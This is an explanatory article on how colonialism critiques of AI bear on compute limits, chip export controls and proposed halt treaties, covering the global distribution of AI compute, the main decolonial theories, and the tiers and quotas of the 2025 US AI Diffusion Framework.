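# Colonialism Critiques of AI Applied to Compute Limits, Export Controls and Halt Treaties

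## How AI can be restricted through computing power, and who owns it

Scholars and some governments describe the AI industry as a new form of colonialism, in which rich countries and their companies take data, labour and minerals from poorer ones and keep the profits and the decisions. People who worry about dangerous AI have proposed to restrict it by restricting computing power. Some want a limit on how large a model anyone may train, some want bans on selling advanced chips abroad, and some want a treaty that stops the most capable systems altogether. People disagree about whom such limits would disadvantage. Some argue that they would preserve the lead of the Global North (the richer, historically dominant countries) over the Global South (the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones), though it is disputed where China and the Gulf states belong. Others argue that the limits would restrain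 the very companies that critics of AI colonialism object to. Both views depend on how the limits work and on who has the hardware now.

### Why compute is a point of control

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. One example is a Microsoft data centre in Iowa of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual account of why policymakers single out compute. Five of its nineteen authors were at OpenAI. An AI model also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those at almost no cost once they are public. Chips are physical objects, and only one person can use a chip at a time.

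The paper's argument rests on four properties of computing power. Large AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. The Iowa site probably has a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds them can cut off a user, by unplugging the chips if necessary. Chips can also be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. Finally, very few firms can make them.

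Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which print the finest circuits and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. This has changed little since 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. New entrants can't change this quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The governments that host these few firms can therefore restrict the world's supply, a power that no government in Africa or Latin America has.

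Some restricted chips still reach China through smuggling, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023.) The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

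Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They also warn that compute controls can centralise power, and note in a footnote that those practising this kind of governance are mostly a handful of countries in the Global North. But they list uses of compute policy that a critic of the North might welcome, including redistributing AI development across countries and changing the overall pace of AI progress.

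### Thresholds, caps, export controls and halt treaties

Most of these rules use a unit called the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set one at 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, a company had to notify the US government and share the results of its safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

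A compute cap is a limit on how much training compute, or how many chips, anyone may use. The executive order's figure of 10^26 operations would have been a cap if the order had forbidden training above it. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a hardware cap, which would limit the connections between chips so that nobody could join enough of them for a very large training run.

An export control is a state's rule requiring a licence to send certain goods, software or model files abroad or transfer them to foreigners. The best-known are the US rules of 7 October 2022, which stopped the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

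A halt treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop AI development beyond a stated level of capability or compute. No such treaty is in force, but one might, for example, ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and let inspectors count each signatory's chips.

### One limit, a quota or a denial

The phrase "compute limits" covers three quite different designs, and much of the argument goes wrong by running them together.

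A uniform limit on computing power holds a start-up in Nairobi to the same maximum as Google, although only Google was close to reaching it.

Under a quota, each country gets an allowance of computing power, and some get more than others. The Biden administration published such a plan in January 2025, with unrestricted access for close allies and caps for most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

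A denial policy bars named countries from getting chips above a certain quality, while other countries can still buy them. US rules against China work this way.

Some rules deny chips to named countries or give countries different quotas, and a critic can point to that ranking in the text of the rule. A uniform limit contains no ranking, so a critic who calls it colonial has to argue from its effects. In practice the designs also mix, because a treaty with a single limit for all its members would probably have to deny chips to states that refused to join.

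A rule's effects also depend on whether it applies to training or to chips. Training builds a model in one enormous computation. Inference is running the model to answer users' requests. Each request takes very little compute, but there are so many that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A cap on training FLOP therefore leaves most existing uses of AI alone. An export control on chips restricts both training and inference, since the same chip can train a model or run a hospital's translation service.

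### Who has the compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map rentable AI hardware around the world. Cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, so the researchers counted cloud regions instead. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers must choose one when they rent AI compute. In October 2023 the researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every region and the Nvidia chips customers could rent there. Three chips mattered for the result, the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). The A100 and H100 are suitable for training large models, while the V100 may be too slow for training but can still run finished models.

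| | Cloud regions | With any of the AI chips | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China (mainland) | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

(The Latin American row adds up the study's country table; its text gives five regions with chips, not six.)

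Africa's only entry is a region in South Africa with V100s. The researchers used these counts to sort countries into three groups. Besides the United States and China, fifteen countries had A100s or H100s. The study calls these fifteen the "Compute North" and classifies all of them except India as part of the Global North. Another thirteen, the "Compute South", had only V100s. The rest of the world is the "Compute Desert", where these providers had no AI chips for rent. The groups don't exactly follow wealth. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is in the Compute South, and the Desert included Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2023. According to the study, the Desert also included every low-income country.

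Export controls explain China's lack of H100s but not Brazil's. The ten experts the researchers interviewed said providers put their best chips in the United States because the first big customers were there and developers can send training jobs there with little loss of performance. Voice assistants and similar products work less well when the server is far away, so older chips for running models have spread more evenly.

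The paper mainly examines what a government can do with the hardware on its soil. A Compute North country could demand an audit before a training run starts. A Compute South country could refuse to let a system run locally, but it has little influence over how developers build it. A poor country in the Desert has neither option. These countries differ in compute sovereignty, the ability to decide what runs on the computing power they depend on.

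The census is a crude measure of quantity. It counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and it omits Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The interviewees thought American regions held more chips of any given type, so a full count would probably widen the gap.

Newer estimates do include quantities. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and data on Chinese production to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. It estimated that 72% of their computing power was in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share also seems to be growing. According to Epoch's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

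A different Epoch AI dataset, which lists large GPU clusters as of May 2025, gives the United States 75% and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) using this data cautioned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems. To try to get round that problem, one writer in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tallied chip supply and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while another estimated demand and reached 2.8 million. Either figure would be about 16% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. However, the supply figure includes chips that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds, and the demand figure depends on a guess that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. China's share seems to be between 10% and 16%, and on any of these counts the United States has several times as much.

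Africa has about a fifth of the world's people, but Guy Zibi of Xalam Analytics estimates that it has only 0.2% of the world's AI compute, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*. In a webinar covered by Okonji (2026) in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*, Zibi put the continent's live data-centre capacity for all purposes at 500 to 600 megawatts. Texas alone had 1,900 megawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026).

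A larger figure, 0.6%, covers data centres of all kinds. It comes from the Africa Data Centres Association, as reported by the news site ITWeb. ITWeb also gives capacities of 360 megawatts for Africa and 5.5 gigawatts for the world, which would make Africa's share over 6%, so one of these figures must be wrong. The world total looks like the mistake, since AI-oriented centres alone came to 13.8 gigawatts in 2024. TechAfrica News (2026) reported a forecast that African capacity will triple by 2030 while the world's quadruples, in which case Africa's share would fall.

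Training capacity is even scarcer than these totals suggest. The writer Dror Poleg added up the training compute of the models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Even in China, less compute goes to training than to running models. ChinaTalk's minimum estimate is about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training models and 431,000 for running them. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest chips in Africa's commercial data centres as limited, poorly documented or "arguably nonexistent".

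These national shares describe where chips are located, but ownership is more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most leading AI developers rent their compute. A researcher in Accra can in principle rent the same machines in Virginia, but Manouan and colleagues point out that cloud companies ask for an internationally accepted bank card, and credit-card penetration in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 4.2% in 2021. The companies also charge in dollars, so renting becomes more expensive each time the cedi or the naira falls.

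Building data centres at home gives a country only partial control over them if a foreign company owns them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a provider must obey the laws of both its home country and its host country. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement can use a warrant to demand data that an American company holds in South Africa.

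## What the colonialism critiques of AI claim

Scholars who call the AI industry colonial mean different things by it. Some are writing about foreign ownership of data centres, and others about personal data, the wages of the people who label it, or whose idea of good medicine or a creditworthy borrower goes into the software. They use similar phrases ("data colonialism", "digital colonialism", "algorithmic colonization") for separate theories, which imply different answers to whether a limit on compute would also be colonial. Most of these scholars were criticising technology companies and did not address that question, and several of the founding texts came out before the US chip rules of October 2022.

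### Coloniality

Most of these writers share the idea of coloniality, which comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, summarise it in *Decolonial AI*. Historical colonialism meant seizing territory, exploiting its land and people, and controlling its society directly. Coloniality is the set of hierarchies that remained after the colonisers left. Quijano located these hierarchies in four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, which includes how people see themselves.

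In the economy, colonial rulers in Latin America reserved paid work and public office largely for white people and forced others into slavery and serfdom. Quijano argued that the worldwide division of labour stayed much the same after independence. In the area of knowledge, Mohamed and colleagues give the example of the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted to end the unquestioned position of English as the language of teaching.

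This concept lets a critic call a company or a technical standard colonial even without an invasion. The risk is that nearly any inequality between a rich country and a poor one starts to count as a colonial remnant. Mohamed and colleagues partly concede this. They divide the world into metropoles, which hold power, and peripheries, which have less of it, but warn that using such pairs carelessly oversimplifies people's actual lives. Scholars who reject the colonial comparison make this objection much more forcefully.

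### Knowledge and imposed values

Mohamed and colleagues mainly ask who decides what counts as knowledge and whose values go into a system. They describe three kinds of harm and five "sites" where they see these harms.

Algorithmic oppression happens when automated decision systems, such as those that police forces, welfare offices and hospitals use, help keep one social group below another. One American program treated patients' medical spending as a sign of need, so it turned Black patients down for extra care more often than white patients.

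Algorithmic exploitation means that an industry takes unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. It happens in ghost work, where badly paid people whom users never see label training data, and in beta-testing, where companies try out unfinished software on real people, often in countries with weak data laws. According to the paper, for example, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British votes. The dates fit only the Nigerian test, since the Brexit referendum and Trump's first election both took place in 2016.

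Algorithmic dispossession occurs when "certain regulatory policies" concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them. This category matters most for compute limits because regulation itself causes the harm. It occurs in AI governance and international development projects. At the 2019 G20 summit, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows that did not reflect their priorities.

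The authors propose three remedies, which they call tactics:

- a "critical technical practice", in which researchers question the assumptions and power relations behind a system while they are building it
- "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery, for instance by designing systems together with the people affected or documenting what a dataset leaves out
- new political communities based on solidarity instead of charity, of which they see a beginning in groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning network

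All of this would change how people build AI and who takes part, but it would not limit how much AI they build, and the paper contains nothing about restricting compute. The paper does criticise an early piece of AI safety work, the Asilomar principles of 2017. It argues that these guidelines concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, and failed to recognise that conflict zones in developing countries feel such security risks first.

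Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, is also concerned with values, but she blames technology monopolies in particular. She writes that colonial governments used force, while today's monopolies dominate through software and infrastructure, for profit, though she adds that the line between state and company is fuzzy. They take data about people's behaviour, which they treat as free raw material. Lenders in Africa, for example, collect borrowers' browsing histories, locations and phone top-ups to decide who gets a loan. Facebook announced in 2016 that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images and presented this as humanitarian help. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to say what is known about the continent.

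Her second charge is that imported tools suit local conditions badly and crowd out local tools. Part of her evidence for the bad fit is an analogy with breast cancer screening. She cites a comparison which found that mammograms, effective in rich countries, did little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger and come to the doctor later. The comparison did not test any AI system, but it is a good reason to test imported medical AI before buying it. As evidence of crowding out, she quotes a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of its software. The claim comes from a web page by the group Knowledge Commons Brasil, which is thin support for a statement about a whole country's market.

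Birhane says explicitly that she rejects a business model, not AI in general or even all AI from the West. She praises a machine-learning model that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to detect disease in cassava plants. So a reader who wants an argument about compute limits has to build one from her remarks on dependence on Western infrastructure.

### The appropriation of data

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias focus their critique on data. In *Data colonialism*, Couldry and Mejias (2018) argue that companies now take the record of what people do, say, buy and feel, much as colonial powers took land. Companies can do this, on their account, because so much of daily life runs through platforms that capture it. Once a friendship or a walk to work has become data, it can be sold. Couldry and Mejias call the ties that result from this capture "data relations". The Berkman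 Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quotes a later definition of data colonialism from a podcast, which describes it as "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life" through digital data.

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, treat colonialism as more than a loose comparison. They accept that today's methods, scale and intensity differ from those of historical colonialism, but argue that the underlying drive is still to acquire territory and resources from which capital can extract value.

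Unusually, people in rich countries also lose out in Couldry and Mejias's theory. A teenager in Ohio supplies data just as a teenager in Lagos does, and the main winners are technology elites in the United States and China. Couldry and Mejias therefore think the division between North and South no longer matters in the same way, though they don't think it has gone. In *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities* (2024), they ask how the capture of data makes existing gaps between countries worse.

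Their remedies are about data too. In 2019 they called for a new legal and regulatory order to make the system "liveable". Mohamed and colleagues list six tasks that the pair set for decolonising data, none of which is a limit on hardware. The tasks include rethinking what data is for, protecting people and naming other worldviews.

### Monopoly over infrastructure

Michael Kwet, who studied technology in South African schools, uses the term digital colonialism for foreign control of a country's digital infrastructure and, through that infrastructure, its economy and politics. He divides the infrastructure into software, hardware and network connectivity. He argues that American companies dominate all three and that their surveillance is closely tied to US intelligence agencies. In his view, this dominance makes the arrangement colonial, and taking data is one of the benefits it brings the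 companies.

In his main example, South Africa, dependence starts in school. The government had a programme, Operation Phakisa Education, to improve schooling with computers, and companies such as Microsoft and Google also run classroom programmes. Children learn on one company's products, and the local technology sector then builds on those products because everybody already knows them. Free internet access through Facebook has a similar effect, since it gives the company control over much of the news people see and draws advertising money away from local media. Schools and users accept these cheap or free products without being forced to, and the drawbacks become clear only when the country wants to stop using them.

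*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) reports research that found that the points where the big American platforms connect to local internet providers are concentrated in the North. More than twice as many countries in the South as in the North had none. Southern providers pay more to reach the platforms, while data that earns money flows the other way.

Of these theories, only Kwet's has an obvious place for compute, since chips and data centres are hardware. The lawyer Renata Ávila, who also writes about digital colonialism, explicitly names ownership of computing power as a source of the technology companies' dominance, along with infrastructure and data. Both object to who owns the machines, which is different from objecting that a country has too few of them. In practice, though, a country with few chips will usually have to rent from the companies that own most of them.

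### Labour and minerals

James Muldoon and Boxi Wu start with the workers, applying Quijano's ideas to what they call the colonial supply chain of AI. The chain begins with mining, for example of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. About 60% of tantalum comes from Africa. Refining and assembly happen mostly in Asia. Workers in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines label the data and filter out the worst material, and well-paid engineers in a few Western cities build the models. The profit goes to those cities, while the miners and labellers are left with polluted water and psychological damage.

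The critics' best-known case is Sama, an outsourcing firm in San Francisco whose Kenyan employees read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse so that OpenAI could keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. If that minimum is before tax, the real gap is smaller. Companies can pay so little because they can send this work wherever wages are low and labour law is weak. Muldoon and Wu trace those differences between countries to colonial rule.

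The facts about pay are less open to dispute than the colonial reading of them. Mohamed and colleagues treat the same work as exploitation but call it a complicated case, because it also brings income and flexible employment. A critic of the colonial reading could say that many industries pay poorly in poor countries and that a given worker's alternative may be worse.

Muldoon and Wu add a third strand, about knowledge, which overlaps with the work of Mohamed and colleagues. ImageNet, a dataset that much of computer vision was built on, drew 45% of its pictures from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, yet developers treated it as representative of the whole world. Muldoon and Wu also observe that training uses more compute every year, and that countries exposed to climate disasters suffer much of the environmental harm. A few writers reject large-scale AI altogether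 because of such harms, but Muldoon and Wu end with examples of AI based on different principles, such as language tools that Māori communities own.

### Where the theories disagree

| Author and term | What is taken | From whom | By whom | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, algorithmic coloniality | Authority over knowledge and rules, as well as labour | Marginalised people, including those in rich countries | Companies, governments and standard-setters | Automated decisions, testing abroad, exclusion from rule-making |
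| Birhane, algorithmic colonization | Behavioural data and the market for local products | Africans | Western technology monopolies | Imported "solutions" and dependence on them |
| Couldry and Mejias, data colonialism | Human life in the form of data | People everywhere | Technology elites, chiefly American and Chinese | Platforms that record daily life |
| Kwet, digital colonialism | Control of software, hardware and networks | Countries of the South | American companies, with ties to the US state | Cheap or free products that are hard to leave |
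| Muldoon and Wu, colonial supply chain | Labour and minerals | Workers and mining communities in poorer countries | Western technology companies | Outsourcing to places with low wages and weak law |

The disagreement matters most in practice when it comes to China. If American dominance is the problem, US rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese firms look like an empire defending itself. Under Couldry and Mejias's theory, they look more like one coloniser fighting another. Muldoon and Wu's theory doesn't settle the matter, because they describe China as a country that European powers exploited and that is now pursuing its own expansion, in Africa and elsewhere.

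### From AI systems to the rules that govern them

Png had already written about governance with Mohamed and Isaac, and she made it the main subject of her 2022 paper. This brings the critique closest to treaties and export controls, because she asks who wrote the rules for AI systems and who gained from the way they were written, rather than what the systems do to people.

She begins with the trend toward "inclusive" AI governance, in which international bodies were inviting more delegates from the South. She doubts that this changed much. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries can take part while the same people as before set the agenda and control the money. By one count she cites, Europe and North America were producing 58% of the world's AI governance frameworks and Africa 1.4%.

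Png then pairs the infrastructural monopoly that Kwet describes with a regulatory monopoly, in which a few rich governments and industries write the technical standards and patent law that everyone else has to follow. The two can work together through patents, since high licence fees can stop a poorer country from adapting a technology it has been encouraged to adopt. Png includes Chinese industry and government, along with those of Europe and North America, among the powers that consolidate control through standards.

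She also thinks the rule-makers have too narrow an idea of risk. Northern discussions, as she describes them, range from biased software to "runaway AI". Southern writers add trade terms, mining, patents and working conditions, and she wants people who live with a harm to have a say in defining it. She proposes three roles for Southern governments and citizens:

- challenging governance arrangements that exclude them
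- acting as experts on how harms work in their own countries
- supplying alternative ways to govern, such as joint decision-making or alliances like the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that declined to join either side in the Cold War

Png acknowledges that a Southern government and its citizens often want different things. When Kenya introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court. A treaty could give Kenya's government a vote without giving one to those groups. Png never discusses compute caps, but she isn't against all prohibitions, since she counts campaigns for moratoriums on facial recognition among the useful forms of resistance.

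The legal part of her argument draws on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a movement whose leading scholars include Antony Anghie. Its members hold that international law took shape under empire and still favours the states that shaped it. On this view, a rule can have the same wording for every state and still be unequal, because some states wrote it to suit circumstances only they enjoy.

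Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) argue in *TWAILing AI Governance* that African states have to adopt AI rules they had little part in writing, much as colonies received legal codes from the imperial capital. They say that earlier laws, made for other purposes, limit how those states can respond. In their account, bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, and world trade rules on intellectual property favour Northern companies and make it hard for African governments to keep data on the continent. They add that the claim that technology is neutral makes this arrangement look like common sense.

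Parts of this argument are imprecise. Effoduh and Mudeyi say that rules such as the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act come out of boardrooms in Brussels, Washington and Beijing, but China drafted neither. They also write that investment treaties prevent countries from passing laws that would hurt foreign companies' profits. Such treaties usually let the company claim compensation, which may deter a government but doesn't stop it from legislating, and Effoduh and Mudeyi's own examples include data protection rules that Nigeria has passed. These corrections don't undermine their basic observation that most African governments had very little influence over the best-known AI rules.

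The essay opens with students in a Nairobi internet café training a model on a borrowed laptop while a Californian start-up uses one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but Effoduh and Mudeyi don't discuss compute caps or export controls. They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, Southern countries to cooperate more, and the pretence of neutrality to end. They also welcome the idea of a United Nations treaty on AI if it redistributes authority and gives Southern countries fair representation in standard-setting bodies.

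### Which theory supports an objection to compute limits

Anyone who uses these texts to argue against a compute limit is applying them to a new case, and some support the argument better than others. Data colonialism supports it least. A training cap takes no data from anyone, and it would leave most of the practices that Couldry and Mejias or Birhane describe untouched, because a loan-scoring model needs only a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model. The labour theory isn't much better. A halt might put data labellers out of work, which is a real objection, but it is awkward to base that objection on a theory that calls those jobs colonial exploitation.

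Kwet offers the best support for the case against export controls and unequal quotas. If a government cannot buy chips, its universities and companies have to rent computing from foreign cloud companies, which deepens the dependence he describes. The category of algorithmic dispossession also fits, since an export control is a regulatory policy and may well concentrate an asset in a few hands. But a country that is free to buy Nvidia's chips still depends on an American supplier, so critics who rely on Kwet also need to explain why owning those chips would bring more independence than renting them. A plausible answer is that a seller can't easily take back hardware it has delivered, whereas a cloud company can quickly close an account.

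A uniform cap is harder to attack in this way, because at first it would restrain only the American and Chinese companies near the frontier. Png and the TWAIL scholars are more useful to someone objecting to such a cap. They would ask who chose the number, whose fears it reflects, who inspects the data centres and who can change the limit later, and those questions apply even when the cap is the same for everybody. Their objection therefore depends on who sets and controls the cap. Suppose two treaties ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Washington and Beijing drafted the first, while African and Latin American states had equal votes in negotiating the second. On this theory only the first is colonial, although both allow a laboratory in Nairobi the same amount of compute.

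## The case that export controls and thresholds hold poorer countries back

Critics say that governments justify compute rules on security grounds but allocate chips according to alliance and wealth. In their account, the US restricts hardware because it fears a rival will use it for weapons and surveillance. It then lets its allies buy freely, makes other countries apply for permission or keep to a quota, and gives its own cloud companies an easier path everywhere. A company in Dhaka that poses no threat ends up renting computing capacity from American companies because it isn't free to build its own. Friedrich List and Ha-Joon Chang made a similar complaint about trade, that rich countries kick away the ladder they climbed.

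Most of the evidence comes from four American decisions, some of which support the charge more strongly than others: the chip controls of 2022, a plan for worldwide licensing in January 2025, the loosening of limits on chip sales to China a year later, and an order in June 2026 that cut off two AI models.

### From controls on China to a licence for everyone

In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, later restated the purpose as keeping certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. Officials also expected those services to use AI to watch citizens "without regard for human rights". In 2023 the bureau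 extended the controls to more countries and began to require a licence for companies headquartered in China or another listed country, even when they bought chips elsewhere.

An ordinary buyer in Kenya or Brazil still needed no licence. The Framework, which the bureau issued a week before President Biden left office, would have changed that. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips "to any end user in any destination". It also required one for the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, but did not control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

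The bureau extended its controls worldwide because Chinese companies had got around the China rules by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that the worry about evasion was reasonable. If buyers in any third country can pass chips on to China, a ban on China is only as strict as the rules in the laxest of those countries. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a country can face a limit because of what others might do on its territory, regardless of its own record.

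Critics can also quote much of the official text. It treats American leadership in AI as a national security interest in its own right, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a critic can find the commercial motive in the regulation itself. In the same pages, officials praise AI's promise for health care, education and climate research, and concede that the world won't get the full benefit unless vetted companies abroad can obtain large numbers of chips. Officials thought vetting would serve both aims. They also wrote that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

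### Where each country fell

The Framework divided the world into three tiers. The memberships below come from *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| | Members | African, Latin American, Caribbean and South Asian members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | None | Few restrictions |
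| Tier 2 | Every country not in the other tiers | Most of them, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | By licence, within a national quota |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, plus Macau | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe; Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela; Afghanistan | Denied |

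Apart from Macau, Tier 3 came from an older list, Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Haiti and the Central African Republic were included because of their embargoes, without anyone having to show that they were misusing AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines much of the world's tantalum, was in the same tier as China. On this point the critics are right that the rule sorted countries by political standing. A defender could answer that data centres are hard to guard in an embargoed state at war, which is true of Sudan but less obviously true of Nicaragua.

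The tiers don't follow the old colonial map very closely, though. Portugal was in Tier 2 with Brazil, as were Poland and Switzerland. South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, were in Tier 1 with Japan.

Each Tier 2 country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, a figure Perkins Coie also gives. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A government could double its country's quota by making certain commitments to Washington.

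The quota took no account of population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same quota of 50,000 as Iceland, with about 400,000. That was tight for India, but far more than most African countries were likely to buy. If Africa has 0.2% of the world's AI compute, as Guy Zibi estimates, and the world has the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts, then Africa has about 34,000 H100-equivalents. With enough money and electricity, Malawi alone could have bought more than that under the Framework.

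The quota also would not have kept a country out of serious AI development, at least at first. A government could have put all 50,000 chips in one data centre and run them at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for large training runs. It would then have reached 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in about two months. But the bureau observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models severalfold each year, so a fixed allocation would have fallen behind quickly. The bureau declined to name allocations for later years.

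### The exemption for small orders, and the route for large ones

Small buyers could buy chips without a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), each final recipient could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per calendar year, or 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to sign a certificate, and the seller had to send a copy to the bureau. The exemption excluded Tier 3 countries and any company with its headquarters or parent company in one.

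Few universities anywhere own 1,700 H100s, so the exemption's limit would rarely have stopped a laboratory in Dhaka, for example, from buying hardware. But according to a US Census Bureau notice, *New BIS License Type C75*, the exemption didn't apply to exports through distributors. Buyers in small markets may well depend on distributors, so the exemption was probably worth less to them than the number suggests.

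The charge is much stronger for large orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of advance approval that companies could seek for their data centres. "Universal" approval was open only to companies from Tier 1 countries, and "national" approval to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3. Companies with either approval didn't use up the host country's quota, but those with national approval had their own allocation instead. If 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* is correct, the ceiling for Tier 2 companies was 320,000 H100s.

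If Microsoft and a Kenyan company had each wanted to put 20,000 H100s in Nairobi, Microsoft, with universal approval, could have built there without using any of Kenya's quota. The Kenyan company could have sought an ordinary licence, which would have used two-fifths of the quota, or applied for national approval. National approval required meeting FedRAMP High, the strictest security level in the US government's programme for cloud services, and passing checks on staff, suppliers and ownership. Microsoft already sells cloud services to the US government and knows these rules well, while a Kenyan newcomer would have had to learn them to buy chips for its own country.

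So the Framework didn't forbid Southern companies to build, but it made building easier for their American competitors. Kwet's theory of digital colonialism describes this outcome quite well, since the country gets a data centre that a foreign company controls. US officials could reply that a large company with a long compliance record is less likely to lose 20,000 chips to a smuggler. That may be true, but the headquarters rule excluded even Southern companies with excellent records from universal approval.

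### Rescission, and then chips for China

Nobody had to comply with most of the Framework, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, another law firm's account, adds that the bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The country quotas therefore can't have done much damage. Critics can cite them as evidence of how officials in Washington thought about the rest of the world, but not as a cause of Africa's shortage of chips.

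The Commerce Department's stated reasons for rescinding the Framework were the burden on American industry and the harm to diplomatic relations. The second reason suggests that complaints from Tier 2 governments may have influenced the decision. Commerce has since denied that it plans to revive the Framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", although 3DTested reported that some of the rules under discussion could be even more burdensome.

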